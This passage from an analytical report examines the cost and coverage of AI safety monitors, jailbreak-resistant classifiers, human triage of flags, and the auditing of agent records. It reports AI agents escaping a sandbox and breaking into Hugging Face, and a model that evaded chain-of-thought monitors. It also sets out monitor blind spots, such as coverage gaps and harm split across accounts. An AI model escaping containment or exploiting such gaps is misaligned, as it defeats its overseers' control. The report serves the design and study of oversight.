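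| System | Computation (2025 version = 100) | Share of real traffic refused | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 version: separate classifiers for inputs and outputs | 100 | 0.073% | 0.0187 |
| One classifier that reads both sides together | 150 | 0.038% | 0.0089 |
| Two stages, with a small classifier first | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.0088 |
| Two stages, with a probe first | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.0051 |

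The 40-fold reduction comes from dividing 150 by 3.5, which gives 43. Compared with the 2025 version, the reduction is about 29-fold (100 ÷ 3.5). This roughly matches Anthropic's percentages, since 3.5% of 23.7% is 0.8%.

The two-stage design accounts for only part of the saving in computation. In the third system, the small classifier used about a third as much computation as the stronger one and escalated around 10% of traffic. By the formula, the two stages together used 43% of the computation needed to run the stronger classifier on everything, and the small classifier accounted for 77% of that. The total saving from the second system to the third was 5.4-fold. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues attribute a threefold saving to the stronger classifier alone, which was newer and more efficient, so adding the small classifier accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.8. Replacing the small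 classifier with a probe, which takes almost no computation to run and escalated about 5.5% of traffic, gave a further eightfold saving.

The size of the drop in refusals also depends on the baseline. Anthropic advertises an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But the paper's table gives the 2025 version a refusal rate of only 0.073%, probably because the researchers reset its thresholds for the comparison, which makes the drop about a third. The system that uses the least computation refuses slightly more than the two before it. The 0.05% comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, during a "shadow deployment", in which a system classifies live exchanges without affecting them.

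The last column shows the number of methods that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions. Paid testers found 13 in 695,000 attempts against the 2025 version and one in 198,000 against the newest. One is too few for a firm comparison. At the 2025 version's rate, testers would have found 3.7 on average in 198,000 attempts, and if the attempts were independent, they would have found one or none about 12% of the time. The evidence that the new system uses far less computation is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it is harder to defeat.

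### Probes reuse work the model has already done

While a model processes text, it computes a large set of numbers, called activations, for every token and normally discards them. A probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight, learned from labelled examples, and adds up the results to score how likely the text is to be harmful. Because the model has already computed the activations, the probe needs only one multiplication and one addition for each.

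Cunningham, Wei and colleagues estimate the computation needed to check the outputs of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. A probe that uses all the model's layers takes about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many. The model needs about 54 billion operations per token to run, so the probe adds less than 0.001% to the total.

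The 2025 study compared how well probes and separate classifiers of four sizes detected harmful prompts, using about 6,500 requests for help with biological weapons and a collection of harmless prompts. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained all the monitors on about 70,000 artificial prompts, and none of the monitors used the model's answers as input.

| Monitor | Assumed cost, as a share of the guarded model | Detection |
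|---|---|---|
| Probe, plain average over all tokens | 0.1% | Worse than a separate classifier costing 0.6% |
| Probe, running average | 0.1% | Between separate classifiers costing 2% and 9% |
| Copy of the model's last layer, retrained | 4.25% | About equal to a separate classifier costing 25% |

Anthropic keeps the design of its models secret, so the compute figures for the probes and the retrained layer are illustrative. The 0.1% figure for the probes looks high compared with the Gemma calculation.

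The two probes in the table differ only in how they combine the scores of individual tokens. One takes a plain average, which can hide a short harmful passage in a long prompt. If 10 consecutive tokens out of 1,000 score 1 and the rest score 0, the average is 0.01. The other takes a running average, which at each token is the mean of that token's score and the previous running average. The monitor keeps the highest value the running average reaches, which is 0.999 in the same example.

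Using either the running-average probe or the retrained layer as a first stage before a full-size classifier cut computation more than tenfold without a significant loss of detection. When 4% of prompts are escalated, the formula puts total computation at 4.1% of that needed to run the full-size classifier on every prompt if the first stage is the probe, and 8.25% if it is the retrained layer. The retrained layer detects more by itself, but it uses 4.25% before any prompt is escalated. The probe was the better choice when total computation had to stay below 5%.

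An important gap in the 2025 study was that nobody had tried to defeat its monitors. The 2026 paper partly fills this gap with the paid testing described above. It also found that the errors of a probe and a separate classifier were more independent than those of two separate classifiers, so the final system averages the scores of a probe and a separate classifier for escalated exchanges. On a fixed set of about 7,000 recorded exchanges, this combination caught more than the separate classifier alone and used a hundredth of the computation. The researchers chose the averaging weights on the same data, which may slightly inflate the detection result.

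The probe used alone flagged more harmless scientific questions than the separate classifiers did. In a cascade, these extra flags add some computation, but a system that refused everything the probe flagged would turn away more chemists and biologists. Probes also require access to the model's activations, so a company that buys answers through a provider can't add one itself.

### Why agents cost more to monitor

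A chat filter can usually judge an exchange by reading one question and one answer, but an agent's action may make sense only in light of what it did 40 steps earlier. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures during internal use of a long-running model that the company's earlier evaluations had not captured. The company paused access and added monitoring of the model's whole trajectory (its full sequence of steps) before restoring limited use.

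How much the monitor reads depends on how often it checks. In the earlier run of 50 steps that each add 2,000 tokens, a monitor that reads the record once, at the end, processes 100,000 tokens. A monitor that rereads the whole record after every tenth step processes 300,000, and one that rereads it after every step processes 2.55 million. A cache avoids much of the repeated arithmetic, as it does for the agent, but frequent checks still take more computation. Checking only at the end takes the least, but it leaves no chance to interrupt the agent.

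OpenAI started with a less demanding approach, in which its monitor for internal coding agents read each session after it had finished. Tarre (2026) described the monitor in March in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*. It used GPT-5.4 Thinking, a reasoning model, to examine the agent's tool use and its chain of thought, the text in which the agent works out what to do. A judge that reasons in writing takes far more computation than a probe.

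*How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) outlines the four layers of monitoring that OpenAI had by October, and NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* describes how they work. Probes screen the traffic and pass suspicious activity to a model that reviews the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. If that model flags the activity, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened and can run code to examine the evidence. For sensitive work, a final automated stage compares the transcript with network logs and other records before deciding whether to alert a person.

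OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the probes did not flag. It does this because it is still studying whether probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news report. This sample can make up most of the reviewer's work. If the probes flag 2% of activity, the reviewer receives 2% + 5% × 98% = 6.9% of all activity. The sample lets OpenAI estimate what the probes miss, because each problem found in it represents about 20 in the unflagged activity.

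OpenAI does not use the probes on reinforcement learning runs (in which a model learns by trial and error) for its most advanced models, or on any internal traffic from Codex, its coding agent. NDTV Profit attributes this to the probes' sensitivity. The reviewer therefore reads all of this work, so the escalation rate in the formula is 100%. It checks at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its record to save space. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.

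The only overall figure available is from August, when Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reported that the expanded system added about 20% to the computation used by the work it covered, and that OpenAI would not bill customers for it. That is some 20 times Anthropic's 1%, although the two percentages are not strictly comparable. Anthropic's system checks conversations for one subject, while OpenAI's checks long agent runs, some of them during training, for many kinds of misconduct. OpenAI has since changed its system's design.

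### How much of the traffic the monitors cover

A monitor also has to be running where the misbehaviour starts. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident began in internal cybersecurity evaluations where, Diario TI reports, OpenAI's misbehaviour monitors were not active.

For *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) had three weeks of access to OpenAI's code and documents and interviewed about a dozen of its staff. They assessed the system as it stood on or before 21 July. They estimated that 75% to 94% of the traffic from internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or a model at least as strong was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. The remaining 6% to 25% was outside the system.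 The share of traffic eligible for monitoring doesn't measure risk, since a few unmonitored hacking tests may matter more than many monitored software repairs.

In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* set out plans to extend chain-of-thought monitoring to all workloads connected to tools. By the end of October, the company was monitoring all internal Codex traffic and every reinforcement-learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, its flagship at the time. It also monitored most workloads of other models that it considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking, as The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described monitoring of frontier models in most internal and external settings, including all internal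 deployments that use tools. By its own account, OpenAI has largely met its goal inside the company. Nobody outside has published an estimate of the new coverage to compare with the 75% to 94%.

A monitor's value depends on what it detects, however little computation it uses. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) treat coverage (how much of the traffic a monitor reads) and the ability to detect misconduct as separate claims, which independent evaluators working inside a developer should test one by one. A monitor would miss about half of the problems if it read all the traffic but recognised only half of them, or if it could recognise nearly all of them but read only half the traffic.

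OpenAI's evidence on detection comes partly from replaying the July incident. In the replay, the new monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents' first escape, more than 30 hours before the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI ran this test itself and already knew what had happened. A real case from September is more convincing, though it is only one case. A model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later.

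Monitors that read the chain of thought also depend on the agent revealing its intentions there. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading these monitors in some cases, according to the system card quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

### Who reads the flags

A flag from Anthropic's classifiers triggers a refusal to answer, which needs no staff. If a person had to review each flag, a service that handles a billion exchanges a day and flags 0.05% of them would have 500,000 to review daily. At three minutes each, that would take 25,000 hours a day, or 3,125 reviewers working eight-hour days. Covering weekends with people who work five days a week would take about 4,400 employees.

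At $20 an hour, the reviewers would cost $500,000 a day. In the earlier illustration, having a 25-billion-parameter monitor read all the traffic cost $280,000 a day, and using a cascade cost $19,000. With the cascade, further savings on computation would hardly affect the total, while halving false alarms would save $250,000 a day.

Reviewers would probably spend most of their time on harmless exchanges. If one exchange in a million is harmful and the monitor catches every harmful one, 1,000 of the 500,000 flags are genuine, and the company pays for 25 hours of reading per genuine case. Three minutes is also far too short to review an agent's record. A record of 100,000 tokens is about 75,000 words, which takes five hours to read at 250 words a minute.

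Reading a random sample of the flags is one way to reduce the load. It works well for measuring how accurate the monitor's flags are, but poorly for responding to individual cases. Reading 1% would take 31 reviewers, who would see 5,000 flags a day and could estimate the share of false alarms quite accurately. But they would see only about 10 of the 1,000 genuine cases. If one person were behind 20 of those cases, there would be an 18% chance that a reviewer saw at least one of them.

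Reviewers who start with the highest scores find far more genuine cases. If the top 1% of flags contained 80% of the genuine cases, the same 31 people would see 800 of them instead of 10. But they would learn nothing about the remaining flags. An unfamiliar kind of harm may get a low score because the monitor's training data had nothing like it, and it would then stay at the bottom of the list every day. If reviewers spend part of their time on random flags, much as OpenAI does with its 5% of unflagged activity, they see slightly fewer likely cases but find out how many the ranking misses.

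A model can also read the flags first. At the 0.2 cents per flag assumed earlier for a judge, triage of all 500,000 would cost $1,000 a day, and even a judge 50 times as expensive would cost only a tenth as much as the human reviewers. If the judge passed 2% of the flags to people, 63 reviewers could read them. But a judge that wrongly dismisses 10% of the genuine cases removes 100 of them a day, and nobody will notice unless people also check some of the dismissed flags. A judge built from a model similar to the monitor may also miss the same cases, so its agreement with the monitor is weaker evidence than a person's would be. Some harm is visible only across many outputs, and neither people nor models can find it by reading flags one at a time.

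OpenAI relies heavily on models for triage. Inside the company, the investigating agents select which cases reach a person, and where paging is switched on, the most urgent security alerts typically arrive within 15 minutes. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI doesn't routinely send flags to its own reviewers in the selected outside deployments it monitors for misbehaving agents. Where the software allows it, the system pauses the conversation and shows the user what it found, and business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams. Customers know best what they asked the agent to do, so this is a sensible way to catch an agent that has exceeded its instructions, but it offers no protection when the customer's instructions are the problem.

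## Steps that must run one after another

Much of the work in evaluations and audits has to happen in order. An agent can't read a program's output until the program has finished, and a developer can't retest a repaired model until the repair is done. These waits set a minimum time for a test, however many machines the evaluator rents. By contrast, a company with 500,000 flags to review each day can speed up the work by hiring more reviewers, because they can review different flags at the same time.

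### How much time extra machines can save

Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the speed-up from N machines when only part of a job can be shared:

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ N).

Here p is the share of the one-machine running time that divides evenly among the machines. If p is 95%, 100 machines finish the job about 17 times faster than one. No number of machines can make it more than 20 times faster, because the other 5% takes as long as before.

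The law treats a job as two blocks, one that divides perfectly and one that doesn't divide at all. A real evaluation has many steps, each of which can start once certain others have finished. For such a job, a scheduling bound is more useful:

time ≤ total work ÷ N + critical path.

It assumes that no machine stays idle while a step is ready to start. All N machines can't be busy for longer than total work ÷ N, because by then no work would be left. The rest of the time, at least one machine is idle, which means every step that could start is already running and the longest remaining chain is getting shorter. That can't go on for longer than the critical path.

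Suppose an evaluation needs 2,000 machine-days of work, including three agent runs of three days each. If each of these runs starts from the findings of the previous one, the critical path is 9 days.

| Machines | Shortest possible time | Longest time under the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 days | 29 days |
| 500 | 9 days | 13 days |
| 5,000 | 9 days | 9.4 days |

Going from 500 machines to 5,000 saves at most four days, and the test takes at least nine days with any number of machines. An evaluator who rented 5,000 machines for the full 9.4 days would pay for 47,000 machine-days and use about 4% of them. Shortening one of the three agent runs by a day would save more time than adding another 5,000 machines.

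If the 9-day chain is the only work that can't be split across machines, Amdahl's law gives nearly the same 13 days for 500 machines. This assumes the other machines sit idle while the chain runs. If they do the rest of the work during that time, the total could be as short as 9 days.

### Where the waiting comes from

The most basic sequential process is generating text, since a model writes each token after the one before. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) recorded about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI. The median speed, including the wait for the first token, was 46.8 tokens a second for Claude Code and 33.9 for Codex. Codex slowed down as its input grew, from about 43 tokens a second with roughly 20,000 tokens of input to about 29 with 185,000.

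In the same sessions, agents spent about 60% of the time between a request and the final reply waiting for tools. Most calls finished almost at once, but the 4% that lasted over a minute made up 85% of all tool time. An average request took 4.3 minutes, and one in a hundred took about 44 minutes or more. These slow requests can delay an evaluator who starts hundreds of runs at once, because the test ends only when the slowest run does. McFadyen and colleagues stopped tool calls after 180 seconds in their software and mathematics tests, which limits the wait but could also prevent an agent from finishing a long calculation.

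The share of time agents spend on tools depends heavily on the task. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026), agents had 5 to 20 minutes to solve problems in astronomy and genomics, some of which involved running or training a specialist model. Tools took 54% to 73% of the time, depending on the model. *Agentic AI Workload Characterization* (Yuan, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) found that tools took at most 28.7% of the time on GAIA, where the agents mainly searched the web.

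Some experiments also take a long time to run. The time limits in MLE-bench and RE-Bench are hours long largely so that agents can train models. Training updates must run one after another because each starts from the parameters that the last one produced.

In an audit, the next question often depends on the last answer. An auditor who finds a gap in a log may ask who had access at the time, and the answer determines which records to request next. If the developer takes two days to answer each request, six rounds take 12 days, even if the auditor reads each answer in minutes. To avoid the wait, the auditor could send every possible follow-up question at the start, but if each question has ten possible answers, six rounds would require 111,111 questions.

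Other chains of questions are easier to shorten. Suppose an agent corrupted a database somewhere in a million logged steps, and the auditor can check whether the database was intact after any given step. The auditor can find the faulty step in 20 rounds by always checking the middle of the remaining range. Checking 999 evenly spaced steps in each round takes two rounds. That requires 1,998 checks instead of 20 but saves 18 days if each round takes a day.

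Test, fix and retest cycles are harder to shorten because each round needs the model from the previous one. Suppose a test takes two days, people need a day to work out what went wrong, and retraining takes four days. Three rounds take 21 days. If ten times as many machines cut the test to five hours, three rounds still take more than 15 days. A developer can try several repairs at once and keep the best, which may reduce the number of rounds. Retesting only the prompts that failed also saves time, but it misses new problems caused by the repair. For example, a model trained to refuse more dangerous requests may start refusing harmless ones.

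### How long 100 million tokens take

At 100 tokens a second, a model needs 11.6 days to generate 100 million tokens. An agent with a budget of 100 million tokens usually finishes much sooner because it uses most of them to reread its own record. If it generates only 2 million new tokens, writing them takes 5.6 hours, plus the time its tools take to run.

The large published budgets, such as those of AISI and Liu and colleagues, count the re-read text, but other tests use different units. According to McFadyen and colleagues, published limits for Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench cover only output tokens, while SWE-Bench Pro limits the number of steps to between 50 and 250. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) counts each output token as two tokens and each cached input token as a tenth of one. By that count, the run with 2 million new tokens would use 13.8 million if all the other input came from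 the cache. Readers can therefore infer little about time from a budget unless the evaluator also states what it counts. Of the 61 sources that McFadyen and colleagues examined, 47 gave no time limit.

Assuming that 2% of the tokens are new is realistic for fairly short runs. In the tests by Wiedmann and colleagues, new tokens made up between 1.7% and 3.4% of the total, depending on the model. In the developers' sessions recorded by Zhu and colleagues, which had much longer records, the share was only 0.34%. At the average speeds in those sessions, a run of 100 million tokens would have about 650 steps. The model would take two hours and the tools three, for a total of about five hours.

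The run with 5.6 hours of writing takes 12 to 21 hours in total if tools take as large a share of the time as Wiedmann and colleagues measured, and just under eight hours if they take the highest share that Yuan and colleagues found on GAIA. In either case, an evaluator with enough machines could finish hundreds of such runs within a day, so the 100-million-token budget is more of a problem for cost than for time.

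### A test whose pace people set

Some safety questions require experiments with people, which take far longer. One is whether AI models help beginners with dangerous laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of this question with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Seventy-seven could use models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as well as the internet, and 76 could use only the internet. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous answers.

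The participants worked on five tasks that represent the main stages of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They had 39 four-hour sessions between 26 June and 22 August 2025. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with AI models did so (5.2%), compared with five in the other group (6.6%), so there was no sign that the models helped people finish.

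The trial can't rule out that the models helped, because so few people in either group finished. When planning it, Hong and colleagues assumed completion rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without. In the cell task, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, though the difference could be due to chance. Those with models also succeeded about six days earlier on average. A later analysis of all the tasks estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62.

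The trial took about 22,600 hours of participants' time. Most of this work ran in parallel, since all 153 people took part over the same eight weeks. A larger laboratory could have taken more people and produced a more precise result, but it would not have finished sooner, because participants had to keep cells alive through three rounds of growth before they could attempt the virus task. Longer working days might have saved some time, but they would not have made the cells grow faster.

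Hong and colleagues dated their paper 18 February 2026, nearly eight months after the trial's first session and nearly six after its last. GPT-5 came out about two weeks before the trial ended, and participants could switch to it, so the models under test changed during the trial. By the month of publication, Anthropic had moved from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.6. The result is therefore a useful baseline for mid-2025 models but weak evidence about the models on sale when it appeared. Hong and colleagues also warn against using it to estimate the worst case.

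### Shortening the chain

Faster text generation shortens only the part of a run that the model spends writing. Amdahl's law also applies here, with p as the share of time spent on generation and N as the factor by which generation speeds up. In the sessions Zhu and colleagues recorded, generation took about 41% of the time. Tripling its speed, roughly the gain from the speculative decoding described earlier, would make the whole run 1.4 times faster, and even instant generation would make it only 1.7 times faster. On GAIA, where tools took only 28.7% of the time, tripling generation speed would make the run almost twice as fast.

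A test on unusually fast chips doesn't measure how much an agent could do in a day at the speed ordinary users get. If the test has a time limit, faster generation lets the agent take more steps, so the score partly measures the hardware. Some methods of speeding up a model, such as storing its parameters with less precision, slightly change the model, so the evaluator has to check that the faster version behaves like the one people will use.

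Evaluators can also restart a long task from saved midpoints. They save the agent's record, its files and the state of its computer at several points in one run, then start new runs from all of those points at once. A 40-hour task split into four equal parts then takes ten hours. Someone has to complete the full task first to create the midpoints, so only later tests are faster.

Starting a new model from saved midpoints doesn't measure whether it would have reached those midpoints on its own. A model that completes each quarter 80% of the time would complete all four only 41% of the time if the quarters were independent. Its actual rate could be lower, because its own earlier work might contain more mistakes than the saved work. A model that prepares something harmful early in a run and acts on it much later could also pass every quarter. Saved midpoints work best in a closed test environment,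 since the evaluator can't restore a live website or another company's server to an earlier state.

Splitting a task into stages avoids a first full run, because the evaluator prepares the starting materials for each stage. Hong and colleagues did this in part by supplying ready-made DNA for the virus task. The stages also gave them more information than the final result alone, since the group with AI models was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps they tracked, even though slightly fewer of its members completed all three core tasks. But no participant had to carry one project from start to finish, obtain the materials or set up a laboratory. A test of separate stages can overestimate what people or agents could do alone, because it leaves out the work of connecting the stages and noticing that an earlier one has gone wrong.

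### One long attempt or many short ones

The evaluator can also replace one long attempt with many short ones that run at the same time. Running ten attempts of 10 million tokens each uses the same budget as one attempt of 100 million and takes about a tenth of the time. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, at least one succeeds 65% of the time. But if the task can't be done in 10 million tokens, all ten fail.

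The comparison by McFadyen and colleagues mentioned earlier covered five tests. They averaged the results over six models and counted the ten attempts as a success if at least one succeeded.

| Test | One long attempt | Ten short attempts | Total budget at which ten became better |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50% | 78% | 23,000 tokens |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 42% | 61% | 219,000 tokens |
| TerminalBench | 66% | 72% | 5 to 10 million tokens |
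| FrontierMath | 63% | 65% | 9 to 10 million tokens |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67% | 70% | 23 to 30 million tokens |

The percentages are for the largest budget on each test. Short attempts helped most on the first two tests, whose questions need no tools.

Newer models gained less from splitting the budget. On FrontierMath's 12 problems, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short attempts than with a single long one. If the trend continues, tests that use short attempts will underestimate the newest models the most.

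Counting any success also assumes that someone can recognise the right answer. That is doubtful for medical questions, and the largest gain in the table was on a medical test.

*The Sequential Edge* (Sharma and Chopra, 2025) compared the two approaches without this advantage. Five open models answered mathematics and science questions in three, six or nine attempts of up to 4,096 tokens each. Parallel attempts were independent, and the most common answer became the final one. In the sequential version, the model could read and improve on its previous attempts. Sequential attempts did better in 43 of 45 comparisons. In the most extreme case, one model solved 76.7% of a set of mathematics problems with sequential attempts and 30% with parallel ones.

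That gap probably overstates the benefit of working in sequence. Reasoning models often need more than 4,096 tokens for a hard question, so some parallel attempts may have stopped before reaching an answer, whereas a sequential attempt could continue from the last one. The budgets were equal only in the tokens the models could write. With six full attempts, the sequential version also re-reads about 61,000 tokens, which would make its total 3.5 times the parallel version's by AISI's method of counting. The paper's results also aren't fully consistent. For one model and test, the main table gives 66.7% for the sequential version, but a table of voting methods gives it at most 56.7%, the same as the parallel result.

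Neither study supports a general rule, but together they suggest how to divide a budget. Many short attempts suit tests made up of separate questions, especially if a program can check the answers. For long agent tasks, it makes sense to give each attempt enough tokens to finish before adding more attempts. The packing puzzle described earlier fits this advice, since three sessions beat both one and ten.

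### Problems that may always need a sequence

A job can look sequential only because nobody has found a better way to arrange it. Adding up a million numbers one at a time takes 999,999 steps in a row, but enough machines working at once can add the numbers in pairs, then keep pairing and adding the results, and finish in 20 rounds.

Complexity theorists, who classify problems by the resources needed to solve them, study which problems allow this kind of shortcut. The class P contains the problems that one machine can solve in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size n. The class NC contains the problems that many machines working in parallel can solve far faster, in time that grows at most as a fixed power of log n. The number of machines may grow at most as a fixed power of n. Addition is in NC, and every problem in NC is also in P.

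Some problems in P seem to have no such shortcut. The standard example is working out the output of an electronic circuit from its inputs. Each gate depends on the results of earlier gates, so a deep circuit can require a very long chain of steps. Every problem in P can be translated into this one quickly in parallel, so a fast parallel method for circuits would give a fast parallel method for everything in P. Problems with this property are called P-complete, or inherently sequential.

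The name rests on the unproved conjecture that P and NC are different. Most researchers believe it, but nobody has ruled out a fast parallel method for the circuit problem. Even if the conjecture is true, it only describes how the time for the hardest cases grows as inputs get larger, so we can't use it to tell whether a particular evaluation needs 9 days or could take 5. Faster chips could also still shorten every step.

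Many waits in testing would exist whether or not P equals NC. If the password for one computer is stored on another, an agent has to break into the one storing the password first, because more computing power won't supply the missing information. Cells in a laboratory take days to grow. For an evaluator, the theory is mainly a reason not to expect a general method for removing sequential steps. It is still worth checking whether a particular chain of steps can be shortened.

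### An analogy from research

Economists face a similar question about research by AI systems. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Epoch AI, 2026), Trammell argues that standard growth models overlook a limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. Doubling a factory's inputs can double its output, but two research teams that write the same paper produce hardly more than one team would. Extra researchers therefore help only if they can divide the work and combine the results.

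Trammell expresses this as a minimum:

effective research = the smaller of (available research effort, effort that can be used at once).

The second quantity depends on what he calls parallelization technology, such as simulators that allow many tests at once or software that coordinates teams of agents. He says the limit exists because experiments contain computations that must wait for earlier ones, and because researchers have to learn from each other's results and avoid duplicating each other's work. His example is a team of engineers trying to double a robot factory's productivity. They can't do it in ten minutes, however many of them there are, because improvements have to go through several rounds of design and testing.

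Trammell distinguishes three outcomes once AI systems do all AI research. If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as effective research inputs, the limit on parallel work makes no difference. If it improves more slowly than those inputs but faster than technology in general, progress still accelerates, but less quickly. If it improves just enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

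Trammell assumes that today's tools set a finite ceiling on useful effort and that raising this ceiling is itself research with the same constraints. He also believes that a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter limit, so historical data provide little evidence about the ceiling. He acknowledges that its size has barely been studied. It could be high for AI systems, because copies of a model can share records instantly and need no training to join a project.

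The analogy with research fits open-ended audits better than repeated sampling. A second identical research project is almost worthless, but a second sample from a model reduces the uncertainty about its failure rate, so large samples don't run into this limit. In an open-ended audit, a hundred copies of one model might all follow the same lead and overlook the same problem because, as Trammell notes, copies of current models have highly correlated biases. He suggests measuring the ceiling by giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem for a fixed time. Evaluators could test audits the same way, giving groups of 1, 10 and 100 agents the same logs for a day and counting how many different problems each group finds.

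## Judgements that need the whole record

Splitting an audit among many judges works only if each judge can assess its part without seeing the others. Suppose an agent creates an administrator account in step 40 of a long run, which is normal when setting up a server, and in step 900 uses that account to delete the backups. Read alone, step 40 looks like routine maintenance and step 900 looks like an administrator deleting files. Only a judge that has read both steps can see that the agent gave itself the permission it used.

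Harmful use can also be spread over many accounts. If 20 accounts each ask for one step of a dangerous procedure, all 20 conversations may pass a filter that would have blocked a request for the whole procedure.

Even within a single record, fixed rules and judge models often miss small problems that add up over several steps, according to *AgentAuditor* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2025). The paper's method gives the judge a memory of earlier cases. A model sorts past records by situation, risk and behaviour, then writes out the reasoning behind the correct verdict for a representative selection. For each new record, the judge receives the most similar cases as examples. With one of Google's Gemini models as the judge, the method classified records as safe or unsafe with 96.1% accuracy on R-Judge, an existing benchmark. But it judges one record at a time, so it can't find harm that appears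 only when two records are read together.

### The cost of looking for links

Suppose an auditor has a record of 50 million tokens and cuts it into 100 parts of 500,000 tokens, because no available model can read it all at once. Reading every part once takes 50 million tokens. To find two actions in different parts that are harmful only in combination, the auditor can have a model read every possible pair of parts. There are 100 × 99 ÷ 2 = 4,950 pairs of 1 million tokens each, so this takes 4.95 billion tokens, 99 times as many. For a record of L tokens in k parts, the general formula is

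tokens to read every group of m parts = C(k − 1, m − 1) × L,

where C counts combinations, as in the formula for pass^k. At the earlier price of $1.20 per million tokens, the costs are:

| What the model reads | Number of readings | Total tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each part once | 100 | 50 million | $60 |
| Every pair | 4,950 | 4.95 billion | $5,940 |
| Every group of three | 161,700 | 243 billion | $291,000 |

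The comparisons can run in parallel, but they produce more false alarms. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of its readings would raise one false alarm in the first row, about 50 in the second and about 1,600 in the third.

Larger parts reduce the number of pairs. With ten parts of 5 million tokens each, comparing all pairs takes only nine times as many tokens as one reading. But the model has to read 10 million tokens at a time, and it may overlook more in such a long text.

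In most pairs, the two parts are unrelated, so the auditor can also choose which pairs to compare. During the first reading, a program could list every account, file and address in each part. If 5% of pairs share an unusual entry, about 250 pairs remain, and comparing them takes about 250 million tokens instead of 4.95 billion. This would find the administrator account in the example but miss an agent that passed the same information along under a different name.

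### What summaries save and lose

Summarising each part and comparing the summaries takes less computation. If a model reduces each part to 5,000 tokens, the 100 summaries total 500,000 tokens, which fits into one reading. The auditor can then look for links across the whole record with only about 1% more input than reading it once.

Summarising can lose important details because the model has to select them from each part without the context from other parts that shows why they matter. A summary of the part with step 40 might mention that the agent configured a server but leave out the new account. If a judgement depends on connecting two such harmless-looking details from different parts, and each has an independent 50% chance of being kept, both will appear in the summaries only 25% of the time.

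An auditor who notices something odd in the summaries can go back to the original text with a specific question. Even a complete second reading brings the total to only about 100 million tokens, roughly a fiftieth of what the pairs need. But if a summary omits both details, it gives the auditor no reason to go back.

### Reading everything once, step by step or from three angles

One experiment shows how much extra computation improves the verdict on records short enough to fit into one reading. In *SearchAuditor*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,243 runs in which agents searched the web and gave a wrong answer. The records averaged 73 messages and 65,100 tokens. Human experts marked the earliest decision that made each run fail, assigned one of six causes, and described a repair with three to five criteria for judging it. An auditing model then had to find the decision, name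 the cause and propose a repair from the record alone.

SearchAuditor works in three stages. First, three audits read the same record in parallel. One has no special instructions, one works backwards from requirements in the question that the agent never checked, and one works forward in time to find where the agent departed from a sensible plan. An adjudicator then receives their reports, an outline of the record and the original messages around each disputed decision. It must cite evidence and may side with a minority of the audits. Finally, another model call writes the repair. Running the audits in parallel means they add little delay, but the adjudicator and the repair call each add to the total time because they have to wait for the previous stage.

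With GPT-5.5 as the model in every role, the results were:

| Method | Fully correct audits | Exact decision found | Average delay | Input tokens per record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read everything at once | 26.6% | 38.3% | 38.5 seconds | 68,900 |
| Check step by step | 21.5% | 31.3% | 326 seconds | 858,800 |
| Keep halving the record | 24.5% | 39.0% | 133 seconds | 203,300 |
| SearchAuditor | 32.3% | 44.9% | 214 seconds | 275,600 |

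The delays and token counts come from a sample of 100 records. Checking step by step used over 12 times as many tokens as reading everything at once and was less accurate. In that method, the model rereads the record up to each new step and stops at the first one it considers decisive, without seeing what happened later. Halving the record did no better overall than a single reading. Halving suited the corrupted database described earlier because the auditor could test the database at any step, but the auditor has no such test for a half-finished web search.

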